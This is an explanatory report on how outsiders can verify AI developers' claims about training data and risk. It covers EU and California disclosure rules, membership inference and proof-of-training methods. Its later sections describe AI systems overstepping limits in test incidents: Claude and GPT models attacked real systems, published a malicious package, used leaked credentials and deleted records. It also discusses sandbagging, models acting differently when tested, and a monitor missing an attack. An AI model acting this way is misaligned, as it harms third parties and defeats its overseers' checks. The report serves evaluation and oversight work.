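A claim that certain data was absent from a model's training data became important in a scientific dispute in September 2026. *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement that about 950 agents running its Claude models had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

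Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both sides could be right about the facts they know. Two groups that search DNA databases for similar patterns may well find the same thing, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Claude learned from the chats. Dates would be better evidence, because training cannot explain the match if the Copenhagen team's chats took place after Anthropic had finished collecting the model's training data. The team's privacy settings would also help, and access logs could show whether any employee had opened the transcripts. The team has its own chats and settings, but Anthropic holds the rest of this evidence.

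In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, Anthropic answers "Yes" to the question of whether it trained the model on data from user interactions. It explains that it may use chats and coding sessions if a user sends feedback about them or otherwise allows it. This is compatible with the September statement if that statement was about another Claude model, or meant only the chats of users who had not given permission. But a registry entry with the words "not trained on user transcripts" would mislead readers about Opus 5.

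### What the EU makes developers publish

Anthropic published that summary because Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires one from every developer of a general-purpose model, including developers that give their models away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. It covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

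- **Size:** one of three broad ranges for each type of data, such as text or images
- **Public datasets:** the names of the large ones
- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has any licensing agreements, and for what type of data
- **Other private datasets:** names only if the public already knows of them
- **Data crawled from the web:** the crawlers' names, the dates, and the domain names that supplied the most content (the top 10%, or less for small companies)
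- **User data:** whether the developer used any, and from which services
- **Synthetic data:** which AI models generated it
- **Processing:** how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content

The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so M's developer would tick the same box as a developer with 2 billion. The form also requires little detail about licensed data, because the copyright holders have signed the contracts and already know about them. M's developer would tick "Yes" without naming either newspaper publisher, so a sceptical reader wouldn't know whom to ask.

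The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and fine one that has not. But the European Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used specific content. A novelist who suspects that M's developer copied her book can go to court or ask the company, which the Commission encourages to answer such requests voluntarily.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests also covered copyright compliance. The requests matter for accuracy because a false reply is more clearly punishable than a false statement in a published summary.

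### Grading the EU summaries

The first systematic assessment of these summaries could measure how well developers had filled in the form, but not whether their answers were true. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses summaries with 242 questions in six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency" score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" score. One evaluator marked each item as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another reviewed the marks. Important items had more weight in the scores.

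A search in January 2026 found only four EU training-data summaries, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The reviewers also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft had not labelled it as an EU summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
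| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The document for Phi-4 was missing whole sections, and some answers did not address the question. Asked on the form whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The "correctness" questions include whether the stated amount of data is accurate, and one of the "completeness" questions is whether the developer left out any large public dataset. The evaluators worked from the summaries and did not have the training data, so at best they could notice contradictions between public documents. A developer that falsely says it crawled no websites can score 100% on that section, because the follow-up questions no longer apply. Bria AI, which states that it trained only on licensed data,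 scored 100% for transparency on crawled data. Blankvoort and colleagues do not suggest that its statement is false.

The team's two Dublin researchers continued their count in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which reported on 7 August that most summaries earned about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. In the summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists kinds of site, such as "math sites", and domain endings such as .com and .org. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used, so nobody could look up which pages that version contained.

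A later tally on AI Accountability Lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none. The lab has graded 64 of the summaries. Small developers that emphasise openness, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, have the best grades. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires much the same information. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California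 AI training data transparency law* (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that revealed no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general days before the state's training data law took effect. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not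 yet shown it was likely to win.

xAI has appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On the other side, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people need this information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026.

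The trade-secret argument has some merit when applied to the exact mixture of data, which competitors could copy. It is much weaker when applied to questions such as whether the data includes copyrighted books. Even if California won completely, readers still wouldn't know whether developers' descriptions were accurate, because the law requires developers to post a description but not to prove it.

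### Looking for one text in a finished model

An outsider who cannot see the training data can look for traces of it in the model. Membership inference methods judge whether a particular text was in the training data by testing whether the model predicts the text better than expected for text it was not trained on.

1. The tester feeds a passage to the model and records the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next.
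2. The tester takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages them. This average is called the loss, and it is low when the passage is predictable.
3. Some passages are easy for any model, so the tester subtracts the loss of a reference model that has not seen the passage.
4. If the result is low enough, the tester concludes that the passage was in the training data.

Suppose M's loss on a page of a novel is 2.0 and the reference model's is 2.3. M then typically gives the correct next token about 1.35 times (e^0.3) as much probability as the reference model. M may have trained on the page, but it may also be a better model overall or have trained on reviews that quote the novel.

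Researchers commonly score these methods by how often they rank a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing scores 50%. In 2023, Shi, Ajith and colleagues reported about 72% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, using old Wikipedia articles as the training texts and new ones as the outside texts. But a difference in age can itself help distinguish the two groups. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) did better than published methods on such tests without consulting the model, using clues such as the dates in a text.

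Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed this clue in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and compared texts from that data with texts that Pythia's builders had randomly set aside. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. Large models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, so each text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts inside it.

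Results have improved since then. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to see what difference the text made. Their attack clearly beat guessing on models with up to a billion parameters, but it scored below 70% in realistic conditions. For many individual texts, the verdict depended so much on randomness in training that it was no better than chance. To do this for M, an outsider would have to train many models on data like M's.

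In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to using these methods as proof. To accuse M's developer, a novelist needs to know the false-positive rate, which is how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had never trained on her book. They argue that outsiders cannot calculate this rate, because it requires models that match M in everything except the book, and only the developer could build those. Outsiders can't use other novels as a comparison either, because they don't know which ones the developer left out, and any novel too new to have been in the data differs from hers in other ways.

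The same paper identifies methods that avoid this problem. The novelist could write 1,000 random nonsense sentences, publish one chosen at random with her book, and keep the other 999 secret. If the published sentence is more predictable to M than all the others, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. She can calculate that without knowing anything about M's data, because she chose the sentence at random. However, the method only works if M has memorized the sentence. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues hid made-up passages in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even for long passages repeated 1,000 times, their detection score was only about 75%.

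Getting the model to recite a long passage is also strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Most books they tested were memorised far less. All of these methods can show only that a text was present. If M can't recite a novel, its developer may still have trained M on it.

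### Testing a whole dataset

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine weak evidence from each one. Suppose the loss on articles in M's training data is lower than on similar articles outside it by one-tenth of the normal spread between articles. This difference is almost useless for judging a single article, because a training article would have a lower loss than an outside one only 53% of the time. If the publisher compares 1,000 articles that it suspects the developer used with 1,000 that the developer cannot have seen, the standard error of the difference is √(2/1000) ≈ 0.045 of the normal spread. The difference of 0.1 is then about 2.2 standard errors, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance roughly 1% of the time. With 4,000 articles in each group, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

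Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *LLM Dataset Inference*. Their method combines several signals that a text was used in training. It uses one part of the data to learn which signals are useful, then tests on the rest whether those signals differ between the suspected training data and set-aside data. In trials with Pythia models, it distinguished training data from set-aside data for every part of the dataset they examined, without false positives.

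It is hard for the publisher to find articles that M cannot have seen but that otherwise resemble the published ones. Unpublished drafts could be less predictable simply because editors have not polished them, and the test would then indicate that M was trained on the published articles even if it was not. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, generate artificial comparison texts and correct for the differences between real and artificial writing, so the result is only as reliable as that correction.

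Some datasets allow a more rigorous test because the order of their entries is arbitrary. If a company publishes 5,000 product reviews in random order, a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to that order than to others. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used this idea to detect contamination in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The test has an exact false-positive rate, but it works only if the developer trained on the reviews in the published order and the model memorized some of that order.

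### Proof of training data

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its data claims can keep a record during training that would be hard to fake afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any procedure of this kind a proof of training data and proposes one.

1. The developer records its training code, every piece of data in the order the model will read it, and the random seed that determines the starting weights. It gives a verifier the hashes, so it cannot change the records later without detection.
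2. During training it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, at regular intervals and records the hash of each one.
3. After training, the verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. For each one, the verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data in the recorded order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint has the same hash as the model in the registry.

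If M's developer secretly used a large amount of other data in a segment of training, the verifier's rerun of that segment will produce noticeably different weights from the developer's. The verifier also needs to check the starting weights, because a developer could train M on pirated books first and present the result as a random starting point.

The verifier can also run a check that needs less computation on data that the developer claims to have used. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. If M shows no such advantage on the data recorded for a segment, the developer probably didn't use that data in that segment.

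The procedure lets a verifier check a claim that certain texts weren't used in training by searching the record. Once the verifier trusts that the record is complete, software can search it for every book in a known pirate library. The verifier still can't tell from the record who owned a text or what its licence allowed. If the developer had another model rewrite the pirated books and trained M on the new versions, the verifier would find only the rewritten versions.

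Small additions are also hard to catch. Graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so repeating a training segment with the same data can give slightly different weights. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could add a little extra data without exceeding that tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters because a small amount of data can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

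The cost depends on how many segments the verifier reruns. Suppose M's training had 1,000 segments and cost $10 million. If the developer cheated in 5% of the segments, 59 random reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those segments. The reruns would take 5.9% of the original computation, or about $590,000. If the developer cheated in only one segment, the same number of reruns would have a 5.9% chance of finding it. Storing the checkpoints adds to the cost. Each checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, including the extra numbers that the training software needs to resume, so one checkpoint of M would take up 840 gigabytes and 1,000 would take up 840 terabytes.

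The idea grew out of proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Proof-of-learning also relies on saved checkpoints and partial reruns. Later researchers found ways to fabricate convincing records with less computation than real training requires. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody could make such a scheme provably secure without a better theory of how training works. Choi and colleagues report that their checks catch all the attacks published by the time they wrote, but new attacks might still succeed.

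Since then, most progress has been in making reruns exact. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer compute at higher precision and record how it rounded certain numbers. A verifier with a different type of chip could then reproduce the training of GPT-2's smallest version exactly, so the check needs no error tolerance that a trainer could use to hide extra data.

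Cryptographers have also built proofs that keep the data secret from the verifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a network with 10 million parameters, but each training step took 15 minutes to prove. M would have 7,000 times as many parameters and might need hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Errors in the inherited record

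An honest developer with perfect logs can still publish a false claim about its training data if it copied someone else's error. Few developers collect all their own data, and most rely on the licence a hosting site lists for a dataset.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a project of lawyers and AI researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources and compared the licences there with those listed on popular hosting sites (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023). The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. M's developer could read "commercial use allowed" on such a site and in good faith write "licensed" in the registry, even though the dataset's creator had allowed only research use. Signed inventories of a model's components would make such an error easier to trace, but they would still contain the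 wrong licence.

Models also inherit errors from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family relationships of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that people often published fine-tuned models under more permissive licences than the originals, in many cases against the originals' terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models into the software that uses them and found that in 35.5% of cases, the software dropped restrictions by switching to a permissive licence.

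The EU summaries have a related gap. Under the Commission's notice, a company that modifies an existing model enough to count as its developer reports only the data it used for the modification, and names the original model. Readers need the original's summary for the rest, but it may not exist yet, because developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one. Blankvoort and colleagues found this problem with SmolLM3, whose summary gave no details of the earlier model it was based on.

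This arrangement depends on developers naming the right parent. If M's developer had fine-tuned a rival's model and claimed to have trained M from scratch, its data statement would omit nearly all of M's training data. But lineage is easier to test than most data claims. Training from scratch starts from random weights, and fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights only a little, so related models have more similar weights than independent ones do. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this similarity to build a statistical test with a known false-positive rate. They applied it to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair.

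That test needs both sets of weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model that is available only as a service. Models memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. If the rival shuffled its data at random and recorded the order, it can check whether M also predicts the later texts better. An unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance was about one in 100 million or lower. Because the test depends on the rival's training records, it gives developers one more reason to keep them.

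### A filter with a measurable effect

Filtering training data can noticeably change what a model can do. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

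Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check these numbers, because the company had not yet released the weights. Moonshot released them on 4 November, so anyone with enough hardware can now try to reproduce the 81%. But the 90.5% belongs to a version that Moonshot did not release, so outsiders still cannot confirm the drop.

Even a confirmed drop would not establish its cause, because Moonshot could have got a similar result by training the model to refuse or fail hacking tasks. A high score would not refute the claim either, since a model can learn much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming.

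Further training on a subject might help show whether a developer filtered it out of the training data or only trained the model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on it, while a model that has only been trained to refuse usually recovers much faster. But this test would be hard to interpret for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which, according to Maier, shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only the later data, the base may have been trained on plenty of hacking material, and the model could relearn quickly even if Moonshot's claim were honest. A registry should therefore ask developers at which stage of training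 they applied each filter.

### Evidence, time and harm

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a model's training data included a particular text, and they can often tell whether an open model descends from another. They cannot show that something was absent from the data, and without the developer's records they usually cannot determine how much data was used or on what legal terms. A newspaper might prove that M's developer used its articles, but no test of M would establish that the rest of the data was licensed or public.

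Some of the evidence also disappears sooner than the rest. Published weights remain available for better tests in the future, but the training logs exist in one place, and a developer may delete its data to save money or limit its legal exposure. Websites change their terms, so a page that allowed copying in 2024 may forbid it now. A registry could preserve some of this evidence with little effort by collecting hashes of the data and checkpoints during training. If a dispute arose five years later, the developer could not pass off a cleaner dataset as the original, although it could still claim to have lost the original.

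Unlike a wrong benchmark score, a false claim about training data mostly harms people who never use the registry, such as authors whose work the developer copied or patients whose records it used. They are unlikely to find out by testing the model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The evidence that it had downloaded millions of them came from the company's own records and testimony, which the authors obtained through the court. Customers can also be harmed if a court restricts the use of a model they have built products on. A developer can correct a wrong score quickly, but the only sure way to remove a text's influence from a model is to retrain it without the text.

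## Claims about risk

The statement that Model M "poses low risk of aiding serious cyberattacks" is a prediction about what people will do with M, so no single test can show it is true. It depends on the threats the developer considered, the tests it ran, the results, its assumptions about users and safeguards, and its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A registry entry often records only that judgement.

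Suppose M's developer reached its conclusion as follows. Its staff considered two threats: a beginner who uses M to write ransomware, and an expert who uses it to find unknown flaws in software. They removed M's refusals and tested it on 40 hacking tasks, of which it completed 3. They assumed that filters would stop most harmful requests and that nobody would steal the weights. Then a manager decided the remaining risk was low enough to release M.

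| Link | In M's case | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Two kinds of attacker | Read the list and argue about what is missing |
| Tests | 40 hacking tasks, refusals removed | Inspect the tasks, settings and logs |
| Results | 3 tasks completed | Rerun the tasks on the same version |
| Assumptions | Filters work and the weights stay secret | Attack the filters, inspect the security, argue about the users |
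| Judgement | The remaining risk is acceptable | Argue |

### The links in M's assessment

Mistakes in a risk assessment are easiest to miss in the list of threats. M's developer did not consider that M might break into a network as an agent with little human direction. If that is the main danger, the developer could still be wrong about the risk even if it tested the two listed threats perfectly. An outsider who sees the list can suggest additions, but no experiment can establish that it is complete.

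The tests can also fail to match the threats. Many hacking tasks are puzzles that a skilled person solves in an hour, while a serious attack may take weeks and involve tricking employees as well as breaking software. An inspector can read the 40 tasks and see whether any resembles an attack on a hospital, but experts will disagree about how well success on the tasks predicts success in a real attack.

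A more direct test is an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. Suppose 9 of 50 beginners succeed with M and 5 of 50 succeed without it. The difference is 8 percentage points, but the standard error is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain it. The developer would need several times as many volunteers to detect a difference of this size reliably.

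The 3 out of 40 result is the part of the assessment most like a benchmark score, and an outsider can check it the same way, by running the tasks again. But the outsider needs a version of M without its refusals and filters. Anyone with some skill can fine-tune the refusals away if the weights are public, but only the developer can supply that version if they are private.

Some of the assumptions are easier to check than others. Testers can attack a filter and count how often they get past it. Even if it stops 99% of harmful requests, a persistent attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. Inspectors can examine how the developer protects the weights. Assumptions about how skilled criminals are and what they will want to do with M are mostly guesswork before release, although the developer's usage logs provide some evidence afterwards. If the developer publishes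 the weights, none of the assumptions about filters holds, because anyone who downloads the weights can run M without a filter.

Two experts could agree on everything up to this point and still disagree about whether the risk is low, for example if M adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone shuts down a hospital. Developers sometimes argue that a model adds little to what attackers can already get from other models. This comparison is reasonable, but the result depends on which other models are available that month. It also lets every developer justify a new model by pointing to the previous release.

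A long chain can be weak even when each link looks fairly strong. If each of the five links had a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all five were sound would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. If a link is broken, the assessment no longer supports calling the risk "low", but this does not show that M is dangerous.

### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

The EU database also contains companies' own assessments that their AI systems are not high-risk. A company can make this assessment for a system in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment. It then avoids most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

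The rule is in Article 6(3). According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the system must not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and at least one of four conditions must apply:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
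- it does preparatory work for an assessment in an Annex III area

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The company must write down its assessment before it sells the system, register the system, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

According to the law firm Freshfields, one example of a narrow procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data. A recruitment tool built on M that copied job titles and dates from CVs into a table might therefore qualify. A tool that ranked the applicants would almost certainly not, since ranking people by suitability for a job is a form of profiling. A tool that summarised each CV in three sentences is harder to classify. The company could call this preparatory work, but a summary that omits an applicant's best experience may determine who gets an interview. The European Commission was supposed to publish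 guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they had exempted in this way. It argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. Companies would still have to document their assessments, and authorities could request them.

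Registration is a small burden by the Commission's own estimate. Dropping it would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total, according to a Commission document cited in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advise on EU privacy law, argued that registration lets buyers examine a company's grounds for claiming the exemption before they use its system, and alerts authorities to assessments they may want to request. They also argued that without registration, companies would be tempted to claim the exemption "without critical analysis".

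The European Parliament and the member states kept the duty to register but shortened the form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, deletes points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, section B. In the original text, which the Future of Life Institute's online edition still shows, point 7 is "a short summary of the grounds" on which the company considers the system not high-risk, and point 9 is the list of member states where the system is available. Point 6 remains, so the company must still name the condition it relies on.

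For the CV tool, the old form would have required an entry such as "narrow procedural task, because the tool copies dates and job titles into a table and does not score anyone". The new form requires only "narrow procedural task" and a description of the tool's intended purpose.

In recital 22 of the regulation, the legislature calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but says the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. It adds that the company must still document its assessment and that national authorities should be able to request it.

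Campaigners replied that the public cannot make such a request. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that "meaningful scrutiny becomes difficult" without the justification and the list of countries. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of several civil liberties groups, welcomes the fact that registration was kept, because authorities might otherwise not have known which companies had exempted themselves. But it objects that the Act gives companies wide discretion over classification and that the public can now see less of how they use that discretion.

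The critics have the better argument on point 7. The company has to write the full assessment anyway, so a short summary would have taken little extra work, and the summary was the only part of the entry where the company had to give an argument. The critics overstate the loss slightly, because a reader can still notice a contradiction between the named condition and the intended purpose. If an entry gives "narrow procedural task" for a tool that "identifies the strongest candidates", an official has good reason to ask for the assessment. The loss of point 9 may matter more to the authorities, because an official in Poland can no longer tell from the entries which exempted systems are on sale there.

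### When a test finds nothing

Developers often base a low risk rating on a test in which the model failed. Even when reported honestly, this result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because a model can fail every attempt by chance. Suppose a model can carry out an attack in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no success (0.98^20), but a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

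The tester may also have made too little effort to draw the ability out, which researchers call under-elicitation. A model may fail because it lacks a tool, runs out of time or refuses the request, and small changes of set-up can greatly alter a score, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. Developers have a strong incentive to find the best settings for an ordinary benchmark, but less reason to keep trying on a hacking test, where a low score makes the model easier to release. A low score shows how the model performed with that set-up, and someone else may get better results from it.

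How much a clean result should reassure an official depends on how often the test would have caught a dangerous model. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that M can carry out serious attacks. If the test catches 95% of models that can, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.6%:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.006

If the test catches only 60% of such models, the same clean result reduces the chance to about 4%, which leaves seven to eight times as much risk. The official cannot tell these cases apart if the registry entry reports "no dangerous ability found" without describing how thoroughly the model was tested.

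Testers can estimate how often they catch hidden abilities by planting one and trying to find it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. This suggests that a test that includes fine-tuning is much more convincing than one that only asks the model questions. It is less clear whether fine-tuning would restore an ability as easily if the model were hiding it strategically rather than because testers trained it to.

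Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. This can happen without anyone designing it, because training may reward careful behaviour in situations that look like tests, and the model may be less careful elsewhere. Current frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use when asked. Models vary in how often they mention unprompted that they might be in a test, and a model may detect a test without mentioning it. A clean result in a test that looks artificial is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

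A bad test result may also overstate the danger, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may do things it would avoid if it treated them as real. Testers who see a harmful action have to work out whether the model would have done the same to a real target. In 2026 they got some direct evidence, because several models had attacked real targets during tests.

### Simulations connected to the internet

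Developers commonly test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret text called the flag. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models entered real systems during such exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake by the company that built the exercises had given them access. The tests also ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models.

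| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software for the Python language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs it attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. It downloaded user data and deleted records. |
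| An internal research model | It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

Mistakes affected several parts of the risk assessment, though there is no sign that anyone lied about these tests. The description of the test environment was wrong, and so was Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents. In July it said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

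Anthropic had changed its mind after a series of experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, they were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

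The first count of the incidents was wrong too. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed some transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. It discovered this only while collecting material for an outside investigator. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Someone writing a risk report in the spring could have stated in good faith that no such incident had occurred.

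Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and no solution within its permitted scope, but has since added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world.

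Anthropic calculated that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, which supports its view that ordinary users are unlikely to meet such behaviour. However, a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A developer that counted the monitor and the model's own caution as two separate safeguards would have been wrong, because the same bad reasoning caused both to fail.

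Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A different assumption failed in that case, namely that the isolation would hold.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident on 28 July. AISI deliberately gave its test internet access, unlike the exercises in Anthropic's four cases. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

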